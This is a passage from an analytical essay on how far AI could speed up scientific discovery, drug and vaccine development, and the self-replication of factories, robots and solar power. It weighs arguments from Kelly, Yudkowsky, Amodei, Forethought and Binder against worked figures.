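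An intelligence explosion might remove chipmakers' caution, since AI companies could guarantee to buy every chip for years ahead, but they would still have to wait for the factories. Chan and colleagues estimate that software alone could make AI progress ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. TSMC's factory in Japan took 32 months, so one begun at the start of such an explosion would still be under construction when progress reached that speed, unless AI had also found a much faster way to build.

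## How far can thinking replace experiments and trials?

Medical researchers often have to wait for the process they are studying, such as a cell dividing or a patient recovering. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks such waits rule out a sudden leap in technology once machines are smarter than people. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he called the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

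Kelly imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading the scientific literature, because the necessary data aren't in it. Collecting them takes experiments, which take days, months or years when done on living things. Similarly, he thought physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly didn't think simulation would solve the problem either, because somebody has to check a simulated cell against a real one, which lives at its own pace.

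This argument is sound against an overnight transformation but much weaker against a fast one, because Kelly accepts that AI would speed up discovery and doesn't estimate by how much. An AI that fitted fifty years of medical progress into five would be consistent with everything he says about cells. His collider example also overstates his case. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, 48 years before experimenters at CERN detected it. Testing the prediction required a collider, but the experimenters needed the theory to know what to look for.

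In a later version, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that intelligence is overrated even within science, since imaginative or persistent people often succeed where the smartest fail. That may be true of people, but a machine that doesn't get tired should be able to persist easily.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in a short story published the same year, *That Alien Message*. In the story, people with an average IQ of 140 notice stars flickering in a code, at one bit a second. The first picture contains 4,194,304 bits and takes about seven weeks to arrive, and the next comes ten years later. People work out much of the physics of the senders' universe from a handful of these pictures.

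Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would have considered general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore single out one theory from about a million equally likely ones. A picture of four million bits could in principle single out one from vastly more, so the limit is far above anything people achieve.

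However, a bit helps to choose between theories only if they predict different values for it. This is the main point of a reply by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other. But two apples falling side by side in a video don't visibly move towards each other, because the force between them is too weak. For apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, it is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure for this distance is ten times smaller, apparently because it leaves out a division by the apple's mass.)

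A viewer could explain the fall equally well by supposing that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force. More frames of the same scene wouldn't show which explanation is right. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a room, the physicist Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal concludes that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did, but would still have needed the experiments.

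Part of this disagreement comes from how titotal reads the claim. Yudkowsky wrote only that the theory would be under consideration, and a good enough mathematician could invent its equations without seeing an apple. titotal is right to reject a stronger claim, that the AI would consider the theory fairly likely. The stronger claim is the one that matters for technology, since an engineer can't build much on one of thousands of candidate theories. Even in Yudkowsky's story, people read the senders' physics papers and order proteins from the senders' laboratories, so they still rely on experiments, though mostly on ones that somebody else has done.

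### Discoveries that waited for a thinker

A real AI would start with all of published science, as titotal acknowledges. It could then make progress by thought alone if the literature contains important things that nobody has noticed.

Some discoveries and inventions came decades or centuries after the relevant observations or materials were available. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. No one explained this satisfactorily until Einstein did, 56 years later. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first famous flight took place in 1783. Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system,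 but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

Biologists found the repeated stretches of DNA now called CRISPR in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria against viruses until 2007. Researchers then had to find out how the system cuts DNA before they could turn it into a tool in 2012. A brilliant reader in 1987 could have saved years by guessing what the repeats were for, but could not have gone straight to editing genes. Such examples are also chosen in hindsight. Many other ideas looked equally promising but were wrong, and it often took experiments to find out which.

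In 2025 an AI system had a chance to find an idea of this kind. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Before they published the answer, Penadés put the question to Google's "AI co-scientist". Two days later it returned several hypotheses and ranked the right one first. The team had published part of the mechanism in 2023, which made the guess easier. They had also spent much of that decade proving the answer, which the AI didn't do. Still, knowing from the start which hypothesis to test would have saved them a lot of work.

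Analysis of existing data can be even quicker. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that researchers used thousands of AI agents to analyse experimental data on millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents connected the effects of disrupting particular genes with the scientific literature and suggested biological mechanisms. Scientists now have to test those mechanisms, which will take far longer than the analysis.

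The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something closer to Yudkowsky's thought experiment. According to AI Productivity, he trained a language model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, removing any mention of later physics. He then gave it the experimental results that had led physicists to quantum theory. At one point the model concluded that light must come in separate pieces, roughly as Einstein proposed in 1905. It also explained particles by comparing them to steam engines and rivers. The model is tiny by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence of what a leading model could do with the same results.

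### Can experiments run faster?

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that experiments are slow partly because there are too few scientists. Laboratories would employ more good researchers if they could find and afford them, so a shortage of researchers must be limiting progress. It would be a strange coincidence if the same laboratories were also already running experiments as fast as physics allows. More scientists, or smarter ones, should therefore find quicker methods. They add that companies complain about the cost of research staff, not about how long physical processes take.

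Gene sequencing supports them. The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003, and a laboratory can now sequence a person's genome in about a day. The modern laboratory has the advantage of using the project's result as a guide, but the improvement is still enormous. Sequencing had been slow because of the equipment, which has since improved.

Other experiments are slow because of what they measure. To find out whether a long-term medicine causes cancer, companies usually give it to rats for two years, because tumours take time to grow. To shorten the study, researchers would have to find a different test, such as an early warning sign in cells, and show that it predicts tumours. A faster instrument would not help. Drug companies complain about such delays because their patents are running out while trials continue, and since 1984 American law has given them back part of the lost time.

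The argument from coincidence therefore shows that experiments can get faster, but not by how much. Loosemore and Goertzel say they can't see where the limits are. They suggest that an intelligence a thousand times greater than ours might produce a thousand years of science in one year, but only if the speed of experiments doesn't become a significant factor, and Kelly argues that it would.

*Think Twice* lists four ways to get more from experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. It cites the Second World War as evidence that progress can speed up, crediting the war with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. It guesses that innovation was three to four times faster than before the war. That estimate is generous, since British engineers demonstrated radar in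 1935 and a German jet flew days before the war began. Still, the war turned these inventions into working equipment very quickly, mainly by giving engineers more money and more colleagues.

Automated laboratories are good at running many experiments at once. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a project in which GPT-5 designed recipes for making protein outside living cells, and robots carried them out. The system tried more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds, about 6,000 per round, and reduced the cost of the protein by 40 per cent. Testing the recipes one at a time would have meant waiting for results more than 36,000 times instead of six.

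More robots would allow more recipes in each round, but the next round can't start until the last one's results are in, so the number of rounds that fit into a year matters a great deal. The waits for biological tests in this table follow Amodei's essay, and the last column assumes a particular length for each wait.

| Kind of test | Usual wait | Successive tests in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer check of a proof | a day or less | 365 or more |
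| Experiment on cells | days to weeks | 26, at two weeks each |
| Experiment on animals | months or more | 4, at three months each |
| Trial in people | often years | less than 1 |

Robots can also produce results faster than anyone can interpret them reliably. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists who examined the data disputed that any of the materials were new, partly because the software had analyzed the measurements incorrectly. Avoiding such errors requires better thinking rather than more waiting, so they should become less common as AI improves.

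### Mathematics has almost nothing to wait for

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a very short time. Mathematicians had worked on it for 35 years when OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The next day the company had a fully verified version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

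OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, gives an idea of how long the search for a proof can take. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September. By 8 September the company had used about 10,000 agents, spent millions of dollars and announced a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on closely related questions, and Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them. If it did, the week doesn't include the time spent finding that direction.

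A February roundup by Anthropic (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro helped with a result in theoretical physics. It spotted a pattern in a few worked cases and guessed a general formula. Another version of the model independently derived the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning. People had chosen the problem and set up the calculation.

AI now produces proofs faster than people can understand them. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its new manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that another OpenAI proof spends pages on routine preparation and introduces the crucial idea without comment. A Lean proof exists, but Yuen writes that it "doesn't give me any understanding".

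This slows mathematics only where people take the next step. An AI can use a verified theorem the day it appears, even if nobody has understood the proof. Mathematics is therefore the one field where progress at something like machine speed is already visible. It can move this fast because checking a proof is a computation, while checking a claim about fluids in a real pipe or a drug in a real patient takes more than computation.

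### Predicting instead of measuring

Protein structures are the best example of computation replacing measurement. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. When DeepMind trained its prediction program, AlphaFold 2, a public archive held about 170,000 structures that experimenters had collected over half a century. In 2022 DeepMind and its partners released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as people had measured.

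AlphaFold shows that slow testing doesn't have to delay every prediction, even if, as Kelly argued, testing a model takes as long as the process it models. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests programs on protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 did so well in 2020 that biologists were willing to use its predictions for proteins that nobody had measured. The tests took time, but scientists didn't have to repeat them for each of the 200 million proteins.

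AlphaFold's predictions are worse than measurements in some respects. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with laboratory data in 2023 and found that even some high-confidence predictions had the wrong overall shape or wrong details. They recommended treating predictions as hypotheses. AlphaFold is also much less informative about proteins that have no fixed shape or that change shape as they work.

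This success would be hard to repeat for all of medicine. DeepMind had an archive of accurate examples in the same format, and the contest gave quick, clear feedback. No comparable archive records what happens inside people when a drug blocks a particular protein. Amodei, drawing on his own work measuring proteins, says that biology often has plenty of data, but that the data are noisy and leave out important details, such as which cells a protein came from.

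Researchers could collect better data, and AI could help plan the work. But before a simulated patient can replace a real one, researchers have to run many trials on real patients to find out when the simulation is accurate.

### Thirteen years to make a drug

Developing a new medicine usually takes more than ten years. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published widely used estimates for each stage, which add up to 13.5 years.

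| Stage | Usual time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | thinking, and making and testing compounds |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 1 year | physical tests |
| Three phases of trials in people | 6.5 years | recruiting, treating and following patients |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 years | preparing and reviewing the evidence |

Most of the thinking happens during discovery, when chemists search for a compound that acts on the right target and then improve it. But they also spend much of that time making compounds and testing them on cells. If half of discovery is thinking, and the thinking took no time, a drug would take 11.25 years to develop, or 1.2 times as fast. If all of discovery took no time, it would take 9 years, or 1.5 times as fast. With instant approval as well, it would take 7.5 years, or 1.8 times as fast. As in Jones's model of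 research, even infinitely fast thinking speeds up the whole process only a little if the slow tasks take as long as before.

Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, reports timings consistent with this. It says it took about 30 months to go from choosing a target to the first human trials of rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. By Paul's estimates, those stages usually take 66 months. If the remaining stages took their usual eight years, the whole project would be 1.3 times as fast as normal.

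In June 2025 Insilico and its partners published the results of a phase 2 trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fallen by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The highest-dose group had only 18 patients, so a larger trial will have to confirm the benefit. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, but the trial took more than a year, mostly because patients joined one by one.

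Better thinking could help more by choosing better drugs. In Paul's estimates, only about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter trials reach the market. If AI could pick only the ones that work, the same number of trials would produce more than eight times as many medicines, though each would still need years of trials.

So far the evidence for better choices is mixed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, far above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with the 34 per cent that Paul and colleagues assumed for drugs in general. Ten drugs are too few to show a difference. The results would fit if AI has become good at designing safe molecules but still can't predict which targets matter in patients.

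### Eleven months to make a vaccine

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster development can go even when people think almost no faster. New vaccines had usually taken about ten years to develop, and the fastest, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four. Moderna's vaccine took just over eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation in the United States.

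| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses, and getting permission to test them | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials in people | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial with about 30,000 people | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| Review by the regulator | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

If the design had taken no time, the project would have taken 340 days instead of 342. The design took only two days because scientists had already spent many years learning how to make messenger RNA safe to inject, and had worked out from related viruses how to hold the key protein in the right shape.

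Some of the other 340 days were physically unavoidable. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and protection takes about two weeks after the second dose to build up fully. Then some participants had to catch the disease so researchers could compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. High infection rates in autumn 2020 made this quicker than usual. The regulator also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half the participants.

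The project saved years mostly by avoiding delays caused by money and procedure. Companies usually finish one stage, study the results and raise money before starting the next. In 2020 governments paid for much of the work, so companies could overlap the trials and manufacture millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Regulators examined data as it came in. None of this required faster thinking, and an AI couldn't do it without the cooperation of governments and companies.

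Amodei says the vaccines were approved in nine months, which is correct for Moderna's, counting from the first injection. He thinks about two months would have been reasonable. The two doses and the wait for protection would take six weeks of that, leaving about two and a half weeks for everything else, including the early trials. Regulators could have met that deadline only by accepting weaker evidence, such as antibody levels, or by letting researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Either might have saved many lives, but it would have been a decision about how much risk to accept. Smarter scientists could not have obtained the same evidence in that time.

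### A century of biology in ten years?

Amodei is the most specific about how far intelligence could speed up biology. He guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times faster. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of good data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold AI back at first, then matter less as AI finds ways around them. For example, it might invent a way to learn from cells what now requires live animals.

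The guess depends on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more intelligence would produce many more such discoveries, for several reasons. The same few researchers often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Successful projects are often small and poorly funded. And most discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

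These points are reasonable, but the first has another explanation. Researchers who make one great discovery get better laboratories, more money and the best students, all of which make a second more likely. Amodei also offers no count of the discoveries, so "more than half" is his impression, though he has worked in the field.

His argument about trials is stronger. He points out that many of them are large and slow because the drugs barely work. Statistics supports this. To detect a drug's effect reliably, a trial usually needs about

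16 ÷ d² patients in each group

where d is the size of the effect divided by the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.2, the trial needs 400 patients in each group. If d is 1, it needs 16. A drug that works five times as well therefore needs only a twenty-fifth of the patients, and recruiting them can be much quicker. However, a smaller trial doesn't make the disease progress any faster. If patients normally decline over three years, even a perfect drug may take a year or more to show its full benefit.

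At 13.5 years per drug, a century has room for about seven generations of medicines if each has to wait for the results of the last. To fit them into ten years, as Amodei's timetable requires, developers would have to finish each generation in 16 months. Amodei expects about a year per drug, and Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took eleven months, so the timetable is possible for diseases in which a treatment shows its effect within weeks. Every such drug would need funding and regulators ready in advance, as the Covid-19 vaccines did.

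For slow diseases the timetable looks too optimistic. If each trial has to follow patients for three years, ten years allow three generations, not seven. Amodei recognises this problem for anti-ageing drugs and hopes for better animal, cell or computer models. As with the rats, researchers would first have to show that a quick test using such a model predicts the slow outcome, so they would have to wait for that outcome at least once.

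Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, but is open to a thousand years of progress in ten. Both are a hundred times today's pace and would leave only seven weeks for each generation of drugs. The longer period is more plausible only because it leaves time for several rounds of trials, in which AI could test an enormous number of independent ideas in parallel. A treatment that depended on seventy successive generations of drugs could not be developed in either period.

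## How fast could factories, robots and power supply multiply?

An AI could send the design for a better robot to every factory in the world within seconds, but the factories would still have to build it. Once design costs almost nothing, the pace of physical change depends on how much physical capital exists (productive equipment such as machines, buildings, vehicles and power stations) and how quickly that capital can produce more of itself.

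A shortage of workers now keeps physical capital from growing quickly, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an AI Frontiers article by Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder writes that nobody gains from a new factory without staff, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could do all physical work, including making robots, most output could go into more factories. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of economic models that such automation would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research.

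How much the number of robots would grow in a given period depends on its doubling time. Going from one million robots to one billion is a thousandfold increase, which takes ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

| Doubling time | From one million robots to one billion |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 years | 30 years |
| 8 years (the pace of industrial robots in 2025) | 80 years |

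A billion robots as capable as people, running around the clock, would work as many hours as about four billion people on 40-hour weeks. That is more than the world's workforce today.

### From one robot factory to two

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It has three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and advising on each task. In the second, robots replace the workers. In the third, very small machines build things, because they take in material faster relative to their weight than larger machines do and can copy themselves sooner.

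Forethought estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies together the gains from bringing average workers and firms closer to the best ones, then doubles the result to account for office workers moving into manual jobs. This estimate seems too high because the best firms owe part of their lead to better machines, and the former office workers would need machines too.

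For the second stage, Forethought estimates how soon robots and factories could double in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers used physical capital worth $5.4 trillion to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that output could become new capital, the stock would double in

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2 years

The calculation leaves out human labour, which makes up about half the cost of making capital, but automated factories could run all night. Better management by AI might shorten the time by a further factor of two to four. Forethought therefore estimates a year or less.

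The second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories within weeks, at a much higher cost. After adjusting for this and for cheaper AI engineers, the estimated doubling time is again about a year. Forethought is less confident in this estimate, and one line of its appendix gives the initial doubling time as "a few years".

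Each doubling should also make the next one cheaper. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) uses solar panels as a guide. Their cost fell by about 20 per cent each time production doubled. At that rate, cost halves after three doublings, which is also Forethought's figure for the economy as a whole. If robots first double every year and the doubling time halves after every third doubling, the ten doublings take about five and a half years instead of ten. Forethought thinks the doubling time could halve after every one to five doublings, which gives a range of two to seven and a half years.

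### An economy that copies itself

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates the fastest rate at which American industries could all grow together, with 2017 technology and robots in place of people. Forethought's first method treats all factories as interchangeable, but Binder accounts for what each industry needs from the others. A lathe, for example, takes steel, electricity and other machine tools to make, while steel takes ore, coal, electricity and machinery. Binder takes these needs from input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. The calculation combines the tables with figures for the equipment each industry owns, using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann.

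| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running as they do now | 1.1 years |
| The cost of robots and computing, plants running day and night | 0.9 years |
| The same, with dearer mining and energy, and construction delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, with part of the output going to consumers | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, and even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about two years. The main limits on growth are power stations, buildings and heavy machinery. The model also supports the doubt about Forethought's first stage. Running every American plant 168 hours a week only slightly more than doubles the growth rate, so better-directed workers could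 hardly get ten times as much from the same machines.

No country could start growing at these rates straight away, because none has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output and would have to make up 17 per cent. In the second part of the series, Binder works out the quickest way to reach the right mix while keeping people's consumption at today's level. On this path, machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress would take 17 months to become ten times as fast, so it would reach that speed long before the power supply had doubled.

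Readers of the series objected that chipmaking would slow everything else down. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies can make up for long delays by expanding capacity further. Expanding capacity works only if companies order early enough. Binder assumes that materials for new buildings sit unused for six months on average, which fits a one-year construction project but not a chip factory.

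The larger uncertainty is whether AI and robots will ever do all the work. Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), was reposted on the EA Forum by someone who commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That criticism is fair, though Binder does answer one version of the worry, that robots might never learn some tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other tasks could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This assumes that they can do the remaining work and live where it is needed.

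### A solar panel that lasts a year

Energy is the slowest sector in an automated economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder calculates that with today's solar farms, the electricity industry needs about 1.6 years to produce the equivalent of its own capital. The fourth part of the series covers how far decades of better engineering could shorten that time.

Binder proposes a solar power system designed to be copied quickly. The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well, turn sunlight into electricity. Batteries store power for the night by converting iron ore to iron, then release it by letting the iron rust. Aluminium cables carry the power up to 1,000 kilometres. Each part only has to last a year, because almost all equipment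 is new in an economy that doubles every few weeks.

Building enough of this system to supply an average of one watt over day and night takes about 0.9 million joules, assuming its materials take as much energy to produce as they do today. A watt is one joule per second, so the system generates that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. Ordinary silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them.

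The factories that make the film, cables and batteries also take energy to build. The faster the system grows, the younger its factories are, and the less they have produced to justify that energy. Binder's full calculation is

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

where g is the growth rate per day. Since g cannot be more than 1 divided by the payback time, the fastest possible growth is about 5.4 per cent a day, a doubling every 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories lengthen that to 16 days. Other versions of the design, with and without batteries or long cables, double in somewhere between ten days and a month, even if materials spend twelve days in transit at every step.

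These figures assume unlimited robot labour and two technologies that nobody has shown to work for a year. Perovskite cells of this kind are not in large-scale production, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also used an AI model, Claude, to estimate how light each factory could be. Most of the results are within a factor of six of present industry, but the delivery vehicles are estimated to need only a nineteenth of the energy that today's trucking industry uses for the same work. Using the present figure for trucks instead raises the 13 days only to about 16.

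Materials and space would eventually limit growth. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present energy use, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium. The film delivers about 40 watts per square metre on average, so matching the present 18 terawatts would take at least 450,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Sweden.

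The sixteen-day limit also covers only energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but that robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains and might be slower. The whole economy could double no faster than its slowest essential industry.

### Fruit flies and the planet Mercury

Forethought uses biology to estimate the fastest that robot populations could ever double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build anything except copies of themselves. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Rat populations, a more cautious comparison, need about six weeks. Forethought concludes that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

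Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that such examples prove physical things can double very fast, but calls them weak evidence about AI, because nobody knows whether the analogy holds and anyone can pick a different one. Elephants, for example, also have brains, but their populations take about ten years to double. Flies are easier to copy than factories, because they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made and only have to make more flies. A self-copying industry would have to start with ore and make everything from ball bearings to computer chips. Binder notes that some algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

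Epoch AI has more confidence in detailed engineering designs such as Binder's. Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt produced an earlier one in 1995. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes their design as a colony of specialised machines that would use sunlight, air and ordinary dirt to build more solar cells and machines. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* reports that the colony would double every six months and could grow from a football field to the size of the continent in ten years. But at that rate, ten years allows only twenty doublings, which would turn a football field into about 5,600 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Delaware. Covering North America would take about six more years.

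*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a much more ambitious design, for sending a self-copying probe to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine able to build more machines from the rock it landed on. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that weight partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. Launching all the probes would use at most six hours of the sun's output, collected with mirrors made from the planet Mercury.

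The mirrors would come from a feedback loop. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use a tenth of the energy to throw material into space, where it becomes more solar collectors that beam energy back to the planet. If each load takes five years to turn into working collectors, the machines dismantle all of Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

Armstrong and Sandberg call this exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They don't predict when anyone will build it. The six-hour figure depends on the 30-gram machine, and nothing like that machine exists. With a 500-tonne machine, based on a design from 1980, the launches would need as much energy as the sun puts out in 754 to 11,400 years.

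The 31-year estimate is also doubtful. The blogger thequantummilkman criticises this part of the plan in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and heat is an obvious problem. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, processing and losses use nine times as much energy as launching. If only a ninth of that became heat on Mercury during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 7,000 degrees Celsius to radiate it away, which is hotter than the surface of the sun. Keeping it at 700 degrees would stretch those four years to about 15,000, unless the machines could release nearly all the heat somewhere else. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core, but their calculation doesn't include any limit from heat.

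### The fastest growth so far

Industry has sometimes grown very quickly, though never all of it at once.

| What grew | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, 2025 | 9 per cent in a year | 8 years |
| World solar capacity, 2022 to 2024 | from 1 to 2 terawatts | about 2.5 years |
| American military aircraft built per year, 1940 to 1943 | from about 6,000 to 86,000 | about 9 months |
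| Humanoid robots shipped, first half of 2026 | 5.3 times the year before | about 5 months |
| Chips in xAI's Memphis data centre, 2024 to 2025 | from 100,000 to 200,000 | about 3 months |

The first row comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), which counts 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025. Most are fixed arms that repeat one programmed movement. Factories installed 542,000 in 2024, about twice as many as a decade earlier, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025).

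Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a very low base. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), but other counts vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100, 22,000 and more than 30,000 for the same six months. In 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), the head of a Chinese industry body says China alone shipped over 40,000. The counts may differ partly because they define humanoids differently. The manufacturer Unitree, for instance, excludes wheeled robots from its production total of about 18,000, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

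American aircraft production in the Second World War shows how fast a government can expand manufacturing when it puts speed ahead of cost. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and turned their factories over to weapons. New plants still took time. Ford broke ground for its bomber factory at Willow Run in the spring of 1941 and did not reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944. By then total American aircraft production was levelling off at about 96,000 a year.

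xAI's data centre in Memphis is among the fastest large construction projects of recent years. The company says it installed the first 100,000 chips in 122 days and another 100,000 in 92 days. It saved time by using an empty appliance factory, and it brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough electricity. Building a factory from the ground up takes longer, but Binder notes that Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days.

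All of these examples relied on the rest of the economy rather than on machines copying themselves. xAI bought chips that Nvidia had designed and TSMC had made, in factories that took years to build. Aircraft makers took metal, tools and workers from other industries. A small industry can double in months this way, but when all industries have to double together, there is no larger economy to supply them. For this reason, electricity takes four years to double the first time in Binder's model, although some industries in it double in months.

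### Mines, parts, cables and neighbours

Binder points out that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth very little. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder's figures deal with the cost of mining, but new mines also take time to open. S&P Global has found that they typically need more than fifteen years to go from discovery to production. Much of that time goes on exploration, studies and permits, which AI and willing governments could speed up. Existing mines can expand sooner.

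For robots, parts are a more immediate problem. Elon Musk told investors in July 2026 that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has "no existing supply chain", according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). He had predicted that thousands would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025, but by that July Tesla had not disclosed any from its new production line. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most critical and expensive parts are not ready for large-scale production.

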